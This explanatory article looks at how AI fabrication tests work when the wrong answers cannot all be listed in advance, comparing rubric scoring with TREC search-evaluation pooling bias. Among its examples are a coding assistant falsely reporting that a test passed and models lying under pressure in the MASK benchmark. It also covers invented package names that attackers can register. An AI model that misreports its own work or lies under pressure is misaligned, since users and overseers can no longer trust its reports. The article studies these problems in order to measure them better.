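# Measuring AI fabrication when the possible errors cannot be listed in advance

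## Why can a test not list every fabrication in advance?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. A fabrication is a specific statement that a system presents as fact although it is false or has no basis, such as an invented citation, a wrong dose or a test result that nobody obtained. Developers and their customers want to know how often each system fabricates, so researchers build tests. These typically put the same questions to several systems and compare the outputs with an answer key, the stored record of what counts as right or wrong. Researchers can often write down the right answers, but listing the wrong ones is much harder.

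A test might ask which dose of dexamethasone, a common steroid, reduced deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19, and which trial showed it. The right answer is 6 mg once a day for up to 10 days, in the RECOVERY trial, as *Low-dose versus high-dose dexamethasone for hospitalized patients with COVID-19 pneumonia* recounts. If the test asked only "what dose helps?", it would also have to accept 20 mg as a defensible answer, because patients in another trial, CoDEX, spent more days off a ventilator after taking 20 mg a day for five days and then 10 mg for five more. Asking about deaths and a single trial limits the right answers to a few phrasings of the same fact.

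The number of possible wrong answers does not shrink. Whole-milligram doses from 1 to 100, taken one to four times a day for 1 to 30 days, make 12,000 regimens, only one of which was used in the trial. An answer can also get the regimen right and the effect wrong. According to *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort*, the risk of death in RECOVERY fell by 18% among patients on oxygen alone and by 36% among those on ventilators, but many other pairs of percentages would look just as plausible to most readers. A system can also cite the wrong study, either by attaching the result to a real trial of something else or by making up a title, five authors and a journal, and nobody can count the ways of doing that.

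A tester can list every possible error for some questions, but not when the format of the answer is free. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide the plausible responses to any prompt into a valid set and an error set. If the prompt asks for a person's birthday as a day and a month, the valid set contains the correct date and "I don't know", and the error set contains the other 364 dates. The paper also reports that three chatbots, asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles with three different years, all wrong. A list of the first two chatbots' errors would not have included the third chatbot's answer.

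Even a list of known fake references for the exact passage being tested may be of little use. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 published passages that had cited an invented reference, removed the reference and asked models to supply it. When models invented a reference, it was generally different from the one that had been published.

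### Fabrication, hallucination, error and lie

AI researchers usually use the term "hallucination", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation", which its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines as confidently stated but erroneous or false content. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. The framework also notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both make software sound human. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations and found no settled definition. Most of the studies compared the output with the system's source text, and only a few compared it with outside knowledge.

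Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries may count that reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, even though it is true. "Fabrication" is a narrower term for a specific statement that is false or unfounded. A coding assistant that says a software test passed without having run it has made an unfounded statement, even if the statement turns out to be correct by luck.

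Counting fabrications requires a working rule as well as a definition. Topaz and colleagues classed a reference as fabricated when its title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. Under that rule, a real paper listed with its real first author and four invented co-authors was still "verifiable", and they scored the invented names separately. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the headline rate would not guess that it excludes invented co-authors.

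Lying is different because it depends on what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person so that this person will believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to a cemetery to look for his comrade, who happens to be there. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith has made an error but has not lied.

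Whether language models have beliefs is contested, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines belief by behaviour, as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. A lie is a statement that contradicts this answer, made under pressure and in a setting where it would mislead someone. A belief is inaccurate if it contradicts the facts.

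By this standard, a model has lied about the steroid dose if it answers 6 mg whenever someone asks neutrally but writes 60 mg when its instructions tell it to promote a high-dose product. A model that answers 60 mg every time is dangerous but has not lied. If a model consistently answers 60 mg but writes 6 mg under pressure, it has lied even though 6 mg is correct, and a fact-checker would miss the lie. A model may also have no stable answer. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Ren and colleagues would record "no belief" in such a case and count no lie, although all three replies are clear fabrications.

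So a model can have a low rate of lying and still fabricate often, or the reverse. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) observes that people often confuse the two, and reserves the word "lying" for questions to which the model knows the answer and has some incentive to give a false one. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes hallucinations as often "honest mistakes", but allows that lies could be classed as a type of hallucination because the term is so loosely defined. Under either classification, a test for false statements requires the facts, and a test for lies requires the model's own answer under neutral conditions.

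### Three ways to score an open answer

Suppose a system answers the dexamethasone question with a full page of text. A tester can check the page against a list of what a good answer contains, or against a list of faults. The tester can also work without a list by splitting the page into separate claims and checking each one against outside evidence, but this takes far more work per answer.

Both kinds of list need a default rule for anything the key does not mention. For the birthday question, the key holds one date and any other date is wrong, so a list of right answers catches every error, including ones that nobody imagined. This rule does not work for a page of prose. The page may correctly say that high doses of steroids raise the risk of infection, and if the key does not mention infections, a default of "wrong" would mark a true and useful sentence as an error. Testers who score long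 answers from a list therefore use the opposite default and do not count anything missing from the key as an error.

### A rubric scored by hand

Long answers are usually scored with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, written either for one question or for many. Positive items add points when the answer contains something good. A negative item describes a fault, so marking it "met" takes points away. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on hospital decision support, asks rubric writers for faults that a reader can mark as present or absent, such as "Mentions wrong medication", worth minus 5.

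HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, made this format prominent in medicine. As Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, describes it, doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries between minus 10 and plus 10 points, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. Add up the points of every criterion that the answer meets, divide by the total of the positive points alone, and cut the result off at 0 and 1:

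score = max(0, points earned − points lost) ÷ maximum positive points

Here is a small rubric of the same kind for the dexamethasone question, with three answers to score. Answer A is correct and complete. Answer B has the right regimen, credits the wrong trial and leaves out which patients benefited. Answer C repeats answer A word for word and adds one sentence citing a made-up study of 2,140 patients in Lisbon as confirming the benefit at 12 mg.

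| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 6 mg once a day | +3 | met | met | met |
| States a course of up to 10 days | +2 | met | met | met |
| Names RECOVERY as the trial | +3 | met | not met | met |
| Says that patients on oxygen or a ventilator benefited | +2 | met | not met | met |
| Gives the dose as 60 mg | −5 | not met | not met | not met |
| Credits the result to CoDEX | −4 | not met | met | not met |
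| Score | | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | (5 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.1 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 |

Answer B loses most of its credit, as it should. Answer C gets full marks, because no criterion mentions a Lisbon study and the extra sentence counts as harmless under the default rule. That sentence contains an unlisted error, which is a real error that no entry in the key describes. The cut-off at zero also hides how much worse one bad answer is than another. An answer with nothing right that credits CoDEX totals minus 4, and one that also gives 60 mg totals minus 9, but both score 0.

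At the scale of these tests, the grader that decides whether an answer meets each criterion is normally another language model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, applied 41,180 criteria to 3,474 summaries. Of the criteria, 28,962 described content to show and 12,218 described content to avoid, and each went to the grading model in a separate request. A grader that works through one criterion at a time has no instruction to look for anything else. It can also misread the criterion. When Gumus sent blank answers to the grader, it marked the penalty for refusing to answer as met for 14 of 30 questions because it treated the blanks as refusals. Rewording the item fixed the problem.

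The obvious fix for answer C is a broader negative item. Gumus's rubric takes away 6 points for any fabricated source, more than the 3 points it gives for the correct direction of a treatment's effect. Such an item covers every invented study, including the one from Lisbon, so a test may be able to list the kinds of fabrication even if it cannot list every instance.

A broad item can cover many fabrications, but it leaves more work to the grader. The grader can apply "gives the dose as 60 mg" just by reading the answer, but to apply "cites a source that does not exist" it has to find out whether the source exists, which is claim checking. Gumus could avoid this problem because the systems under test had to search the literature with tools that kept a log, and a program compared each citation with the log. A chatbot that answers from memory leaves no such log. A list of broad items may also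 be incomplete. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 types of clinical error, drawn up with the help of clinicians, including "evidence fabrication" and "dosage error". It does not present the list as exhaustive, and it holds that in practice the possible errors "cannot be enumerated in advance".

### Where the listed errors come from

The two negative items in the small rubric look sensible. Their author may have chosen them from experience, since tenfold errors are a familiar hazard in prescribing. More probably, the author put the question to a couple of chatbots, saw 60 mg in one answer and CoDEX in another, and wrote those errors down. This is a natural way to work because it limits the rubric to mistakes that systems really make and spares the author from guessing among 11,999 wrong regimens.

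But a key made this way is a non-random sample of the possible errors, because every entry comes from the few systems whose outputs the author read. A third chatbot, with different training data and tendencies, may make different errors. Its scores will depend on how far its errors overlap with those in the key and on how the default rule scores the rest.

People who evaluate search engines faced this problem first. They could not read millions of documents for every query, so they pooled the top results from some engines, judged those, and counted every other document as irrelevant. They have argued for decades about whether this is fair to later engines, whose results were not in the pool.

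## How does pooling work, and was it fair to systems outside the pool?

Researchers compare search engines using a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a list of topics that each describe what somebody wants to find out, and an answer key that records which documents are relevant to which topic. The answer key takes the most work because people have to read the documents. The best-known collections come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of workshops that NIST has organised every year since 1992. For TREC-8, in 1999, the organisers had about 528,000 documents, mostly news articles, and 50 topics. Judging every document against every topic would have required more than 26 million decisions.

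The assessors made 86,830. The procedure, as Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin describe it in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), went like this:

1. Research groups ran their search systems on the 50 topics and sent in a ranked list of documents for each one. The full set of lists from one system is called a run. TREC-8 received 129 runs from 41 groups.
2. The organisers picked 71 of these runs, as many as the budget for judging allowed, and took the top k documents for each topic from each run. At TREC-8, k was 100.
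3. For each topic, they merged the 71 lists and struck out the duplicates. What remained was the pool. The systems had returned many of the same documents, so 355,000 places on the lists came down to 86,830 documents to read.
4. An assessor read each document in the pool and marked it relevant or not relevant. Across all topics, 4,728 were relevant.
5. Every document outside the pool counted as not relevant, both for these systems and for any system that somebody tried on the collection later.

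Step 5 is the default rule of search evaluation. Soboroff (2010), in *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, calls it the pooling assumption and says it isn't true. Evaluators hope that if the pool is deep enough and the systems are good and varied enough, few of the unread documents will be relevant and the gaps won't favour any system. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, distinguishes between fair and reusable keys. A key is fair if it has no bias against any of the systems that helped to build it, and reusable if it is also fair to systems that did not. The long argument has been about reusability, since most people who use a TREC collection download it years after the workshop.

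### Average precision

Most of the early results in this argument are changes in a score called average precision. Precision at a given rank is the share of relevant documents among all those down to that rank. For one topic, take the precision at each rank that holds a relevant document, add these values up, and divide by R, the number of relevant documents in the key:

average precision = (sum of the precision at every rank that holds a relevant document) ÷ R

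A relevant document that the system does not return adds nothing to the sum but still counts in R. The mean over all topics is "mean average precision", or MAP, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose that the key for a topic contains three relevant documents, A, C and D, and that two systems return five documents each.

| Rank | System X | Precision | System Y | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, relevant | 1/1 | A, relevant | 1/1 |
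| 2 | B | | F | |
| 3 | C, relevant | 2/3 | C, relevant | 2/3 |
| 4 | D, relevant | 3/4 | G | |
| 5 | E | | H | |
| Average precision | | 2.42 ÷ 3 = 0.81 | | 1.67 ÷ 3 = 0.56 |

Now suppose that X was not in the pool and that no other system returned D. Nobody read D, so it counts as irrelevant, and R drops to 2. X scores 1.67 ÷ 2 = 0.83, and so does Y. Neither score fell, but X lost its lead. The error is larger when the unread document is ranked near the top. If X had put D first and moved A, B and C down a place, the full key would have given it 0.92. The key without D gives it 0.50, well below Y, although X is the better system.

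### From complete judgments to pools

In the first test collections, such as those from Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield experiments in the 1960s, people judged every document against every topic. According to Soboroff, Cleverdon held that complete judgments mattered more than having many topics. Soboroff puts the practical limit of this approach at ten or twenty thousand documents, though the last fully judged collection that Soboroff knew of, from 1998, had 43,000. Karen Sparck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in a 1975 report to the British Library on an "ideal" test collection, and TREC was the first to carry it out.

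Evaluators could accept gaps in the key because they mainly wanted to know which system was better. Slides from NIST on the Cranfield tradition answer critics by explaining that the scores are relative, not absolute. Systems are still ranked correctly with a key that misses half of the relevant documents if the gaps lower every system's score about equally.

Whether they do lose equally has to be tested. Donna Harman of NIST had assessors read the second hundred documents from each list in TREC-2 and TREC-3, and they found about one new relevant document per run. Justin Zobel studied the question further in a 1998 paper on the reliability of large retrieval experiments, using TREC-3, TREC-4 and TREC-5. According to *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007), Zobel found that the pools had missed many relevant documents, especially for topics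 that already had many. So estimates of recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system returns, were probably too high. A strong system from outside the pool could also get too low a score. But the effect on most systems was small, and Zobel concluded that the collections were reliable for comparing them.

### The leave-out-uniques test

Zobel reached that conclusion with a test that Buckley and colleagues call "leave out uniques", which treats each pooled run as if it were a newcomer. For each run, the test removes from the key every relevant document that only that run contributed, because the key would have lacked those documents if the run had never taken part. The run is then scored again, and the key is restored before the next run is tested. The average change in score is an estimate of how much a real newcomer's score would fall because it was outside the pool.

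On average, scores changed by 0.5% in TREC-5 and 2.2% in TREC-3. This version of the test is slightly too lenient, because research groups often submit several variants of the same system, so a document that only their system can find appears in two or three runs and doesn't count as unique to any of them. The stricter version, which leaves out the whole group, gave an average change of 0.8% for TREC-8 and 1.1% for a collection of web pages in TREC-9. Scores move by about as much when a different assessor judges the documents or the organisers choose different topics, so evaluators treated these changes as noise and called the collections reusable. The test is still in use. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) applies the group version to keys that language models produced.

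Some runs lost much more than the average. Soboroff reports that the worst-hit run in TREC-8 lost 9.9%. It was a "manual" run, in which a person had taken part in the searching. No fully automatic run lost more than 3.85%. Percentages can also exaggerate small losses, since a very poor system whose score falls from 0.002 to 0.001 has lost 50%, even though the change is tiny.

Two collections for cross-language search, in which the query is in one language and the documents are in another, did much worse. The average change was 6.3% for the TREC-8 collection and 8.0% for the 2001 collection, which had Arabic documents. In the Arabic collection, 9 of the 28 runs lost more than 10%. For 7 of the 25 topics, a single group had supplied more than half of the known relevant documents. Only ten groups took part, and they searched in quite different ways, so each found relevant documents that the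 others had missed.

A year later the organisers built a second Arabic collection with nine groups, and only one run lost more than 5%. The organisers had also handed out shared tools, including translation dictionaries and a program for reducing Arabic words to their stems, and Soboroff suspects that these made the groups' results more alike. If so, the runs lost less partly because they had fewer unique documents to lose, not just because the key was better, and a newcomer that didn't use the shared tools might have fared no better than before.

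### The run that searched differently

The clearest case of an unfair pool came from a collection everyone had expected to be good. In 2005, TREC reused 50 old topics on AQUAINT, a new set of 1,033,461 news articles. The pool drew on 50 runs, which were more varied than usual and included some that involved human searchers. The organisers could read only the top 55 documents from each run instead of the usual 100, but experiments on older collections suggested that this would do little harm.

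One of the fifty runs, sab05ror1, came from Chris Buckley's company, Sabir Research. Most systems built their queries from the words of the topic. Buckley instead started from the documents that assessors had already marked as relevant to the same topics in an older collection. He chose the 250 most frequent terms in those documents and tuned the weight of each term until the query separated relevant from irrelevant documents in that collection. The queries reached a MAP of 0.90 there because they had been fitted to its answers. On AQUAINT the run scored 0.266, slightly above the middle of the field.

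The run contributed 2,750 documents to the pool, and about 405 of them were relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. No run in the main TREC collections had ever had such a high proportion of unique relevant documents. The runs that came closest were usually among the best of their year and had a person weeding out bad results, whereas this one was automatic and mediocre. If it had stayed outside the pool, its score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266, a loss of nearly a quarter. The next-largest loss was 12%, for the top-ranked run, a manual one from the University of Maryland, and no other run lost more than 8%. The average change across all fifty runs was 3.2%, which would not have caused concern on its own.

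Buckley and colleagues traced the anomaly to the topic titles. Each title is a few words long, and most search systems rank documents that contain those words above those that don't. For a topic titled "airport security", an article about baggage scanners and passenger checks may be relevant without using either word, but it will rank lower. If 40 articles in a small collection contain the title words, a pool that goes down to rank 55 has room for some that don't. If the collection doubles in size and 80 articles contain them, those articles can fill all 55 places, leaving a pool of only articles that contain the title words.

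To check this, they measured how often an average title word appeared in a set of documents. It appeared in 59% of the relevant documents in the key for the old collection and 72% of those for AQUAINT, and the figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the same 50 topics. It appeared in only 39% of the documents that sab05ror1 returned, compared with 60% for the other runs, and in 53% of the 405 relevant documents that only sab05ror1 contributed to the pool. So AQUAINT did contain relevant articles with few title words, and the other systems had not brought them into the pool. This happened both for topics with few known relevant documents and for topics with many.

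Another possible explanation is that the two collections contain different kinds of text and had different judges. Buckley and colleagues find this unlikely. Both collections are mostly news, and the older documents are longer, so if anything they should contain more title words. The unique documents from sab05ror1 are better evidence because assessors read them and found them relevant.

### Why similar systems cannot reveal a shared bias

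Without sab05ror1, the problem would probably have gone unnoticed. The leave-out-uniques test removes only documents that a single participant found. If every system in the pool misses the same kind of document, those documents never enter the key, and the test cannot show how their absence affects scores. If the pool consisted of fifty copies of one system, no run would have any unique documents and the average change would be exactly zero, but the key could still lack most of the relevant documents. A small change in the test may therefore only mean that the participants resemble one another, although a large change is a real warning.

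This seems to have happened with two much larger TREC collections, each of 25 million web pages. The 2005 version had an average change of 3.9%, close to that of AQUAINT, and its organisers were puzzled that it looked so sound. But participants had to submit searches that used only the topic title, and many groups were working on speed instead of new ways of searching. On average, a title word appeared in nearly nine out of ten of the known relevant documents. Buckley and colleagues believe these keys are biased too, but admit the evidence is circumstantial, because no run like sab05ror1 took part.

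A high share of title words does not by itself prove that a pool is biased. A smaller web collection from TREC-8 had a share of 85%, so the same team built a run for it in the style of sab05ror1 and had an assessor read the first 15 unjudged documents for each topic. They found less than one new relevant document per topic. The pool had apparently been deep enough for a collection of 250,000 pages.

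### Neural search as a natural experiment

From the late 2010s, search systems began to use neural networks that match a query to a document by meaning, even if they share few words. The title-word problem should hurt newcomers like these. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues, 2020) used a 2019 TREC event at which both neural and traditional systems had contributed to the pool. The task of finding documents had 43 queries and 38 runs, 27 of them neural and 11 traditional. The researchers built a smaller key from a random half of the traditional runs, scored all the other runs with it, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the full key. They did the same with half of the neural runs and repeated each procedure ten times. Whenever they drew a run for the pool, they added the same group's other runs,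 so that no near-copy of a pooled system could be counted as a newcomer.

They compared two orders using Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The table gives the averages for two scores, NDCG@10 and MRR. NDCG@10 rewards relevant documents in the top ten, giving more credit to those ranked higher, and MRR depends only on how high the first relevant document ranks.

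| Score and source of the pool | Traditional systems outside the pool | Neural systems outside the pool | All systems outside the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10, traditional pool | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| NDCG@10, neural pool | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| MRR, traditional pool | 0.44 | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| MRR, neural pool | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

An answer key built from traditional systems' results ranked the new neural systems by MRR no better than chance. Someone with only that key could easily have concluded that neural search was worse than traditional search, even though the ten best systems at the event were all neural.

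The comparison is not quite even, though, because each neural pool drew on about thirteen runs (half of 27) and each traditional pool on only five or six (half of 11). The neural pools were therefore larger and supplied more of the full key used as the standard. That may be why the traditional pools did no better than the neural ones even at ranking other traditional systems, and much worse by MRR. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger and more varied set of runs might have given more reliable results. All the pools were also very shallow, at ten documents per run. Zobel had already found that the quality of a key falls off sharply at a depth of 10, but not at 50.

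Voorhees and colleagues tried the experiment with a deep pool and real new judgments. They ran three neural systems and two modern versions of a traditional one on the TREC-8 collection, added 52 old runs that had not been in the original pool, and took the top 50 documents from each. TREC assessors read the 3,842 documents that had never been judged and found 158 relevant ones, about 4%. They found none for 18 of the 50 topics. The researchers then ranked all 134 runs twice, first with the original judgments and then with the new ones added. Tau between the two rankings was 0.993 for MAP and 0.999 for precision in the top ten.

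The title of their paper refers to old collections in general, but they re-judged only this one and expect similar results for TREC-6 and TREC-7. They also note that they used the neural systems without adapting them to news articles, and that two of the three did worse than the plain traditional system. Better-adapted systems might have found more of the missing documents. Voorhees and colleagues concede that a "magical" run could exist that would be scored unfairly with the old key, and that only reading the whole collection could rule it out. They think it unlikely, since such a run would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on many topics.

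Something like this did happen for one topic, Topic 432, which had 28 known relevant documents and gained four more. One of the neural runs rose 53 places in the ranking for that topic, though its score was still tiny, at 0.019. The change disappeared when scores were averaged over 50 topics.

More recent collections can include neural systems in the pool from the start. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track*, describe one for searching Chinese, Persian and Russian news with English queries. It has between 2 and 5 million documents per language and runs from twelve teams. When they left out the unique documents of one run at a time, tau was close to 0.99. When they left out whole teams, it was 0.98 for a score on the top 20 results and 0.95 for recall in the top 1,000. These results are good, and much better than those for the Arabic collection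 two decades earlier, but this test cannot detect relevant documents that every system in the pool missed.

The largest loss comes from outside TREC. Researchers studying how to find videos from a text description had been reusing captioned videos collected for another purpose. They used each caption as a query and counted only its own video as correct. Many captions fit several videos, so Rodriguez, Azab and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting FIRe with FIRE*, had people judge the top ten results of three models. On a widely used set of 1,000 test videos, the best model, CLIP4CLIP, put a correct video first for 42.4% of captions under the old answer key and 67.4% under the new judgments.

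They then scored CLIP4CLIP as a newcomer, using judgments for only the other two models' results. It scored 43.0%, which was 24.4 percentage points lower than its score when it was in the pool. The other two models each lost 0.2 points when they were treated as the newcomer. Their top tens overlapped by 44%, so each was covered by the other's judgments. CLIP4CLIP's top ten overlapped with each of theirs by only about 6%, so its score depended on having its own results judged.

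### Why the findings differ

A pool made from the top ten results of two other models is very small, and much of the disagreement is due to depth. TREC-8 took 100 documents from each of 71 runs, in a collection half the size of AQUAINT. The depth a pool needs depends on how many documents could enter it, which is why a depth of 55 was too shallow for AQUAINT although 50 had looked sufficient before.

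Pooling also depends on how many relevant documents each topic has. The NeuCLIR organisers managed with the top 25 or 50 documents from millions partly because they had screened the topics. An assessor checked thirty documents for each topic, and the topic was dropped if more than twenty were relevant. Even so, between seven and eleven topics per language had so many relevant documents in the pool that the organisers doubted they had found nearly all of them. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the 2021 collection from another TREC event contained so many relevant results that money for judging ran out, and nobody could say whether a new system's unjudged results were relevant. Vague topics probably make this problem worse. In the 2026 study of keys made by language models, the keys were least reusable when the model had seen only the topic's title and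 no fuller description of what counted as relevant.

Variety among the pooled systems helped TREC-8 more than anything else, and much of it came from people. Manual runs alone supplied 1,131 of its 4,728 relevant documents. When Voorhees and colleagues removed these documents and added the results of neural systems instead, the neural systems recovered fewer than 100 of them. AQUAINT showed that variety is not enough, because a new system may differ in a way that none of the pooled systems does. Its overlap with the pooled systems seems to be a better guide to whether the pool is fair to it. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) tested eleven systems on four sets of questions, leaving out one family of search models at a time. In two sets, 8 and 10 pairs of systems swapped places in the ranking. One pair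 swapped in a third set, and none did in the set where the families returned the most similar results. Their remedy is to judge whatever each new system adds, which is one of several corrections that evaluators have developed.

The studies also measure different things. Rodriguez and colleagues report a loss of 24.4 points, but CLIP4CLIP would still have come first of the three by a wide margin, so tau would have been 1. Tau can also be high when one system's rank changes a lot. With 134 runs there are 8,911 pairs, and a tau of 0.993 means that about 30 of them changed order. Those could be 30 harmless swaps between near-equals, or one excellent system falling from first place to thirtieth. In the TREC-8 study they were mostly harmless, and none of the five new runs moved by more than two places. During the pandemic, TREC built a collection of COVID-19 research in several rounds, and slides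 by Voorhees show how the ranking of the first-round runs changed when the second round's judgments were added. Tau was 0.945 for precision in the top five, but one run had moved 33 places.

So a high rank correlation is good evidence that a key is fair to most systems, but weaker evidence that it is fair to the one unusual system that somebody may care about most. For search, evaluators at least know the direction of the error. An unjudged relevant document can only lower a new system's standing relative to the pooled systems. Buckley and colleagues conclude that if a new method beats the published TREC results on a biased collection, the improvement is real, because the gaps in the key put the method at a disadvantage. The methods at risk of being underrated are those that seem to bring no improvement. Their 2007 example was a system that looks for concepts instead of particular words.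 It might return many relevant documents that lack the title words, get no credit for them, and look no better than the system it was meant to replace.

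## Whom does the bias favour when the key lists errors instead of right answers?

When an answer key lists relevant documents, new systems are at a disadvantage because they get no credit for relevant documents missing from the key. A key that lists fabrications favours new systems instead, because they aren't penalised for any fabrications it omits.

### The coverage formula

Let e be the number of fabrications that a system really makes on a test. Let c be the key's coverage of that system, meaning the share of those fabrications that the key can register. If the default rule treats everything else as harmless and the grader makes no mistakes, then

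measured errors = c × e

The formula also holds if e is a rate. It follows from the definition of coverage, so it needs no experiment, but each system has its own coverage, c. If the author read a system's outputs while writing the key, c is close to 1 on those outputs, as long as the author noticed and recorded every error. For a system whose outputs the author didn't read, a key of specific errors covers only the fabrications that also appeared in the outputs the author did read.

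Suppose that a pooled system has a coverage of 1. The newcomer then looks better whenever

newcomer's true errors < pooled system's true errors ÷ newcomer's coverage

At a coverage of 0.9, the newcomer can produce up to 11% more fabrications than the pooled system without scoring worse. At 0.5 the limit is twice as many, and at 0.25 it is four times as many.

The differences between leading models can be small enough for this bias to reverse their ranking. Programmers rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public registry, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models nearly 40,000 programming questions each and checked the doubtful package names against the live registries.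 Of the package references in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, 3.63% were to invented packages, compared with 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. A list containing all of Haiku's invented references but only 70% of GPT-5.4-mini's would produce rates of 3.63% and 3.51%, wrongly ranking GPT-5.4-mini ahead.

The ranking can also depend on whether e is measured per package reference or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five models per package reference but the lowest per answer, at 2.15%, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Even with better coverage, evaluators would still have to choose which rate to report.

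The measured figure is c × e plus any false alarms. A grader may mark a fault as present when it isn't, as Gumus found with blank answers. An entry in the key can also stop being an error, as happened when about 1% of the invented package names in Churilov's study became real packages within six months. There is no obvious reason why these false alarms should favour newcomers.

### The same counts, two opposite rankings

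Suppose an author builds a key from the outputs of systems A and B, and system C arrives later. A produces 10 items of the kind the key lists, B produces 8 and C produces 12. The key contains all of A's and B's items but only the 3 of C's that A or B also produced, so C's coverage is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25.

| System | Items produced | Items in the key | True and measured place if the items are relevant documents | True and measured place if the items are fabrications |
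|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2nd, measured 1st | 2nd, measured 3rd |
| B | 8 | 8 | 3rd, measured 2nd | 1st, measured 2nd |
| C | 12 | 3 | 1st, measured 3rd | 3rd, measured 1st |

C ranks last if the items are relevant documents, even though it found the most, and first if they are fabrications, even though it made the most. A and B stay in the right order in both cases, so an author who tried the key only on those two systems would notice nothing wrong.

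At this level of coverage, C would have to make more than 32 fabrications to look worse than B and more than 40 to look worse than A. A and B produced 18 items between them, so the key can hold at most 18 entries, and C can lose points for at most 18 different fabrications, however many it makes. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of TREC's COVID-19 collection, makes the same counting argument about relevant documents. Shallow pools can find only a limited number of them, and nobody can tell whether a pool is too shallow without judging more documents.

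The change of sign also affects which results a reader can trust. Buckley and colleagues could accept a newcomer's win over pooled search systems as real, because the gaps had worked against it. With a list of fabrications, the newcomer's losses are the reliable results. If C triggers more entries than A, then C fabricated more, leaving false alarms aside. If C triggers fewer, it may fabricate less, or it may just make errors that aren't on the list. The incentives are reversed too. A research group gains from having its search run included in the pool, as sab05ror1 showed, whereas an AI developer gains if the list is drawn only from other companies' outputs.

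This argument rests on definitions, and no published study appears to have tested it directly on negative rubric items. To do so, researchers could write the items from some systems' answers, score a left-out system with them, and check every claim in that system's answers to count the errors that no item penalised. This would be the leave-out-uniques test with errors in place of relevant documents. Package names would suit it well, because researchers can check the registries to see which names are invented.

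Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used a stored list of real packages from 2025 as a key of right answers and counted any name missing from it as invented. The list lacked packages that people had registered since. Those versions also counted some correct code as wrong, because the name a program uses to load a package can differ from its name in the registry. Fixing both problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The gaps in the list of real packages had made the models look worse, and gaps in a list of invented packages would have had the opposite effect.

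### Leaving out what the key does not cover

One response is to leave unlisted items out of the score instead of counting them as harmless. Search evaluators have tried this with unjudged documents. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes three ways to treat such documents, all with drawbacks. Evaluators can count them as irrelevant, remove them from the ranking to leave a "condensed" list, or report the range between the lowest and highest scores the system could have.

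Suppose a system ranks an unjudged document first, an irrelevant one second and a relevant one third. Condensing the list removes the unjudged document, so the relevant one moves up to second place and the precision at its rank rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Newcomers return many unjudged documents, so condensing moves many of their relevant documents up. This is why, as Sakai explains in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, condensed lists tend to overrate newcomers, while the usual rule tends to underrate them.

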